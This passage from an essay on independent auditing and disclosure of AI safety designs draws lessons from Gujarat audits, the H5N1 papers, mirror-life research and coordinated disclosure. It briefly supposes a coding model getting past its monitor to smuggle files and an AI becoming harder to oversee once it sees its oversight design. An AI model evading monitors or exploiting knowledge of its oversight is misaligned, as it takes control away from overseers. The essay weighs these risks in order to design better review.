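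Apollo could make this complaint because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers might have taken a favourable report on a small part of training as an answer to all four questions. Transluce has similarly promised to publish which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. This gives OpenAI more reason to approve requests, though it can still refuse them.

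### Three dismissals

Researchers inside a company take a bigger personal risk than the evaluators it invites in. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

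The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company that holds dangerous or commercially valuable information has to be able to enforce its rules, including on people who work on safety. But a policy may be vague enough for a manager to apply it only to unwelcome conversations.

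What the remaining employees believe about the dismissals matters as much for the quality of reviews as what happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten employees know about a flaw and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If the dismissals cut each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. Nobody has measured how the dismissals affected OpenAI's staff, but a company could reduce employees' fear of talking to evaluators by stating in advance, in writing, what they may disclose.

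### Deadlines before standards

The US government is now pressing companies to arrange outside checks. In September 2026, Anthropic and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

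The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor who starts in December can look for errors in a safety design but will not yet know the minimum the government expects. The companies could use the first month to negotiate access and agree on which systems the auditor will examine. If they sign narrow contracts before the standards are issued, they may be reluctant to widen them later.

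A deadline for hiring an auditor also leaves open who chooses the auditor, what they may see, and who reads an unfavourable report. The accord is voluntary, and if each company picks and pays a firm, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The Gujarat system was stricter in one way, because the auditor's report also went to a regulator with legal power to close the factory.

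### What the trial supports

The Gujarat trial changed who chose the auditors and how they were paid, but not what they were asked to do or who received their reports. Current disputes in AI are mostly about access and publication, as the comparison below shows.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | The factory chooses | Researchers assign one at random | By agreement | By agreement; OpenAI approves each team member |
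| Payment | The factory pays | A central fund pays | No fee; Anthropic supplies free tokens | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Scope | Standard visits and measurements | The same | By agreement | By agreement; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Report | To the factory and the regulator | The same | Public, after Anthropic's redactions | Public, after any redactions; full findings to a board committee |

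The trial therefore doesn't directly support the deeper access or fuller publication that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits. The case for those rests on other evidence, such as the private answers that led METR to correct or withdraw objections. But the trial does support their worry about each developer negotiating its own audit contracts. The Gujarat auditors were qualified and had a legal duty to report accurately, yet most wrote what suited the factory that hired them.

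A regulator or an industry body could copy the payment reform fairly easily. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund would pay evaluators a fixed rate high enough to cover a thorough review. This would also help evaluators without donor support like METR's. The fund would need protection from the developers, since a board full of their representatives could withhold work from an evaluator they found inconvenient.

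Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where more certified auditors applied than the trial needed. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a developer may have good security reasons to reject some of them. With only three or four acceptable evaluators, most would soon have worked with every large developer and would expect to do so again. But they would have less need to please any one developer if no developer could refuse to work with them again.

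The organiser could instead choose the subject of the review at random. Suppose a risk report has ten sections and the evaluators have time for three. If the developer picks them, it can leave out the one it is least sure of. A random draw would give that section a 30% chance of a close reading in each report, and about a 66% chance of at least one across three reports (1 − 0.7^3). If reviewers had drawn sections of Anthropic's reports this way, someone might have examined the safeguards against biological weapons during the eleven months when its filters had a gap. The same approved people could read the sections under the same confidentiality terms, so the developer would not have to make anything more public.

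## When publishing a design could itself cause harm

Developers redact safety documents partly to protect trade secrets, but some redactions protect other people. A published safety design may help someone misuse a system, for example by showing which dangerous requests its filters miss. It may help rival developers build more capable models faster. An AI system could also become harder to oversee if it had access to a design that describes how people oversee it.

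### Secrecy as the default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, went further than most in acting on these worries. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep most results inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

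In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that safety work may also show people how to make AI more capable, and that it is hard to predict when this will happen. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for each number. It doesn't make computers faster, so publishing a safety idea of this kind carries little risk. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell which kind of idea it would find, so it preferred to wait before publishing.

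Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before releasing it more widely.

Thinking freely helps people produce ideas but doesn't show them which are wrong. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems. Those researchers were also the people best placed to find MIRI's mistakes. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed the policy partly because it would generate data about its consequences. That data would be incomplete, however, because outsiders can't count the errors in results they never see.

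The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worried mainly about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, the leaders will be close together. A careful developer may then lose its lead to a careless one if, after getting an advanced AI to work, it spends six months building a method to control it. The same could happen if the safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower.

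This is an argument against publishing what makes AI capable. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers soon find out when they have overestimated their system's abilities, because it fails at the task. They may take much longer to discover that they have overestimated its safety, so they have more to gain from outsiders' views on safety than on capability.

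Bostrom also noted that open development could lead many laboratories to use the same code, which could give their AIs the same flaws. Companies could likewise copy a published safety design before anyone had checked it properly.

The main reply to these arguments is that secrecy also hides flaws from people who would fix them. Police forces used the TETRA radio ciphers for decades without knowing that one of them was very weak. Secrecy can also fail as a defence, which is the reason for Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

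### Who gains more from publication

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. They borrowed these arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when such arguments hold, which depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

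Whether publishing a design would cause harm depends first on whether a fix exists. Programmers can often repair a software flaw completely within weeks. By contrast, a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour defend against it.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. A company can repair its website for everyone at once, but locks have to be replaced building by building. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and owners could protect themselves fully only by replacing the whole system. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible for publishing, although he had followed the normal practice of computer security. Some weaknesses are even harder to remove because they come from something useful. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, but people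 still find it useful to recognise colleagues by their voices.

Finally, publication gives attackers less help if they would have found the flaw anyway. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

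Whether publishing a design makes it safer can depend on how quickly flaws are fixed. Suppose a secret design has one flaw, which attackers and defenders would each take 100 months on average to find. Publishing the design cuts this to 10 months for attackers and 2.5 months for defenders. If discoveries happen at random at these rates and a fix takes one month, the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed falls from about 50% to 28% with publication. If a fix takes a year, publication raises that chance from 56% to 76%, because attackers have much longer to find the flaw after defenders do.

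Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were considering research that people could misuse, and many safety measures are easier to repair. A developer can fix a monitor on its own servers once for everyone, but once people have downloaded a model, its safeguards have to be fixed separately in each copy.

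### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish the papers.

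In December 2011, all 23 members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted to redact the H5N1 research, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). The government was to set up a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed. *Science* asked for a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists.

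Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. Both teams revised their papers and supplied new data, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm soon, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as deadly as the original,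 and that officials were not equipped to use the data soon. The two sides disagreed about what the virus could do even though all eighteen people had read the same manuscript and questioned its author.

The vote is also weak evidence about whether redaction was a good idea, because members could no longer choose it. Ken Berns, who sat on the board, told Holtcamp that no good international system existed for passing on the details and that no agency would take the job. CTV News reported that export-control law would have prevented the sharing anyway, and that a member said the board would have preferred to keep its original advice. Maher writes in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had in effect left only full publication or none. An AI developer that plans to show dangerous details only to trusted reviewers should therefore have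 the reviewers, contracts and secure computers ready before it writes the document.

One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had planned the March meeting in a way that produced this result. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes, reports his objection that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so they had a stake in the decision. He also objected that nobody who tracked H5N1 on the front line spoke about whether the data would help. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rejected the charge and said Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

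Secrecy made such disputes harder to settle. In *H5N1*, Susan Ehrlich (2014), another member of the board, recalls that inaccurate leaks and comments from people who had not read the papers hurt the credibility of the board, whose members had sworn not to reply. She also thought someone should have considered the danger when the scientists designed the experiments. US policy has since moved in that direction. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a series of rules that require officials to review such research before the government funds it.

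### A warning ten years early

Most molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. No such organism exists, but a few scientists had hoped to make one.

A group of scientists studied the danger of mirror bacteria before making their concerns public. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) say that some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and that most had at first doubted the danger was serious. The paper's 38 authors worked in nine countries and included specialists in immunology, plant disease, ecology and biosecurity, according to JCVI, the research institute where one of them works.

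They concluded that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that many natural predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria could then spread widely and cause lethal infections. In December 2024 the group published this conclusion in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe.

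Including people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria made the review more convincing, because they had a reason to look for flaws in the argument. But someone who remained unconvinced would probably not have signed the paper, so the list of authors can't show how many experts read the analysis and rejected it.

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's first test, the group had a strong reason to stay silent, because it thought no drug or other countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread in the wild. But attackers could not use the warning yet, because making such a bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and funders could refuse to support the work in the meantime. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* argues for disclosing the problem and discussing it while the technical barriers are still high, because scientific progress will lower them. The bird flu board did not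 have that time, because the altered viruses already existed.

Adamala and colleagues asked other experts to challenge their analysis and planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria, And Are They A Threat To Humanity?* reports that one of the authors, Michael Kay, said nobody yet had enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. In 2025 another author, John Glass, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving difficult and that scientists still have to decide which research to forbid. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete mirror genome but allow research on individual mirror molecules, because these could become long-lasting drugs.

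Publication also lets other people work on defences. Researchers had suggested studying how to detect mirror bacteria, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

### Private first, public by a fixed date

Software security researchers use coordinated disclosure for flaws that are dangerous to publish at once. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that can fix it and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The finder then publishes, usually even if the company has done nothing. The private period avoids giving attackers a head start, and the deadline discourages the company from postponing the repair indefinitely.

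A publication deadline only pressures an organisation that fears publication. For example, NIST kept a suspect random-number generator in its standard for six years after researchers publicly explained the danger.

An AI developer could use the same sequence for a whole safety design. A panel or a few outsiders with full access would look for flaws first, and the developer would have a set time to fix what they found. It would then publish as much of the design as it safely could, along with the findings, and anyone could search for what the first reviewers had missed. The reviewers should control the deadline, which should be counted from the day the developer receives a finding. If it were counted from the day the developer agreed the finding was correct, a long argument would delay publication.

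Some flaws will take longer to fix than the deadline allows. If the coding model in the file-smuggling example can get past its monitor, and a better monitor is a year away, the company can take the model off the network and publish on time. Building owners could not take their locks out of use in the same way, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A model that will be offered for download therefore needs a thorough private review before release.

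If several companies use the same safety technique, whoever finds a flaw in it has to warn all of them privately. This takes longer and makes a leak more likely.

### What to publish, and when

A safety design contains several kinds of information, and a developer can decide about each one separately.

| Part of the design | When to publish | What secrecy or delay costs in detection |
|---|---|---|
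| The safety claim, its scope, the hazards considered, the assumptions and the structure of the argument | At once | If withheld, outsiders can't notice missing hazards or faulty inferences |
| Known weaknesses and the tests that revealed them | After the fix, or on a fixed date | Outsiders can't check the evidence before the developer decides on release |
| Training methods that would help rivals | When rivals have them anyway | Outsiders can't check claims about how the developer trained the model |
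| Passwords, and working instructions for weapons | Never | Only reviewers with private access ever look for errors there |

In the file-smuggling example, the company could publish its argument immediately, and an outsider could then point out that flagging an attempt does not stop it. The company could publish the 200 test attempts after repairing any weakness they revealed. It should keep the network diagram private while the network is in use, because the diagram would help an intruder. Keeping it private does little harm as long as some reviewer can inspect the network.

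The figures from the theoretical comparison of restricted and open review allow a rough estimate of the total loss from delaying or withholding publication. Suppose a design has 20 flaws, with ten in material the developer can publish at once, six in material it can publish later, and four in material it must keep private. Three outsiders with full access each have a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, and 200 public readers each have a 1% chance of finding any given flaw in the material they can see.

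If the developer publishes nothing, the three outsiders find about 13 of the 20 flaws. Publishing the first part raises the total to about 16, and publishing the second part later raises it to about 18. Publishing everything at once would have raised it to about 19. The delay leaves about two flaws undiscovered until the second part is published, possibly after the model is in use, and keeping the rest secret permanently leaves about one more undiscovered.

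That one flaw could be the worst of the 20, such as a way around the filters that stop a model from helping people make biological weapons. The developer can make up most of the loss by giving the private part to a second team of three outsiders. If they worked independently, they would find about one more of the private part's four flaws. A second private team is more valuable if few of the public readers actually read what the developer publishes.

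Somebody also has to decide which material is too dangerous to publish. A developer that decides alone may be tempted to withhold material that is merely embarrassing. To guard against a similar conflict of interest in biology, Ehrlich proposed an independent commission with its own staff and budget. An agency that had funded the research could take only a limited part in the commission's discussion of it. In AI, evaluators who have seen the whole design could check the developer's decisions. The developer would tell them what harm it expected from publishing each passage it wanted to withhold, and if they disagreed, they could say so publicly without revealing the passage.
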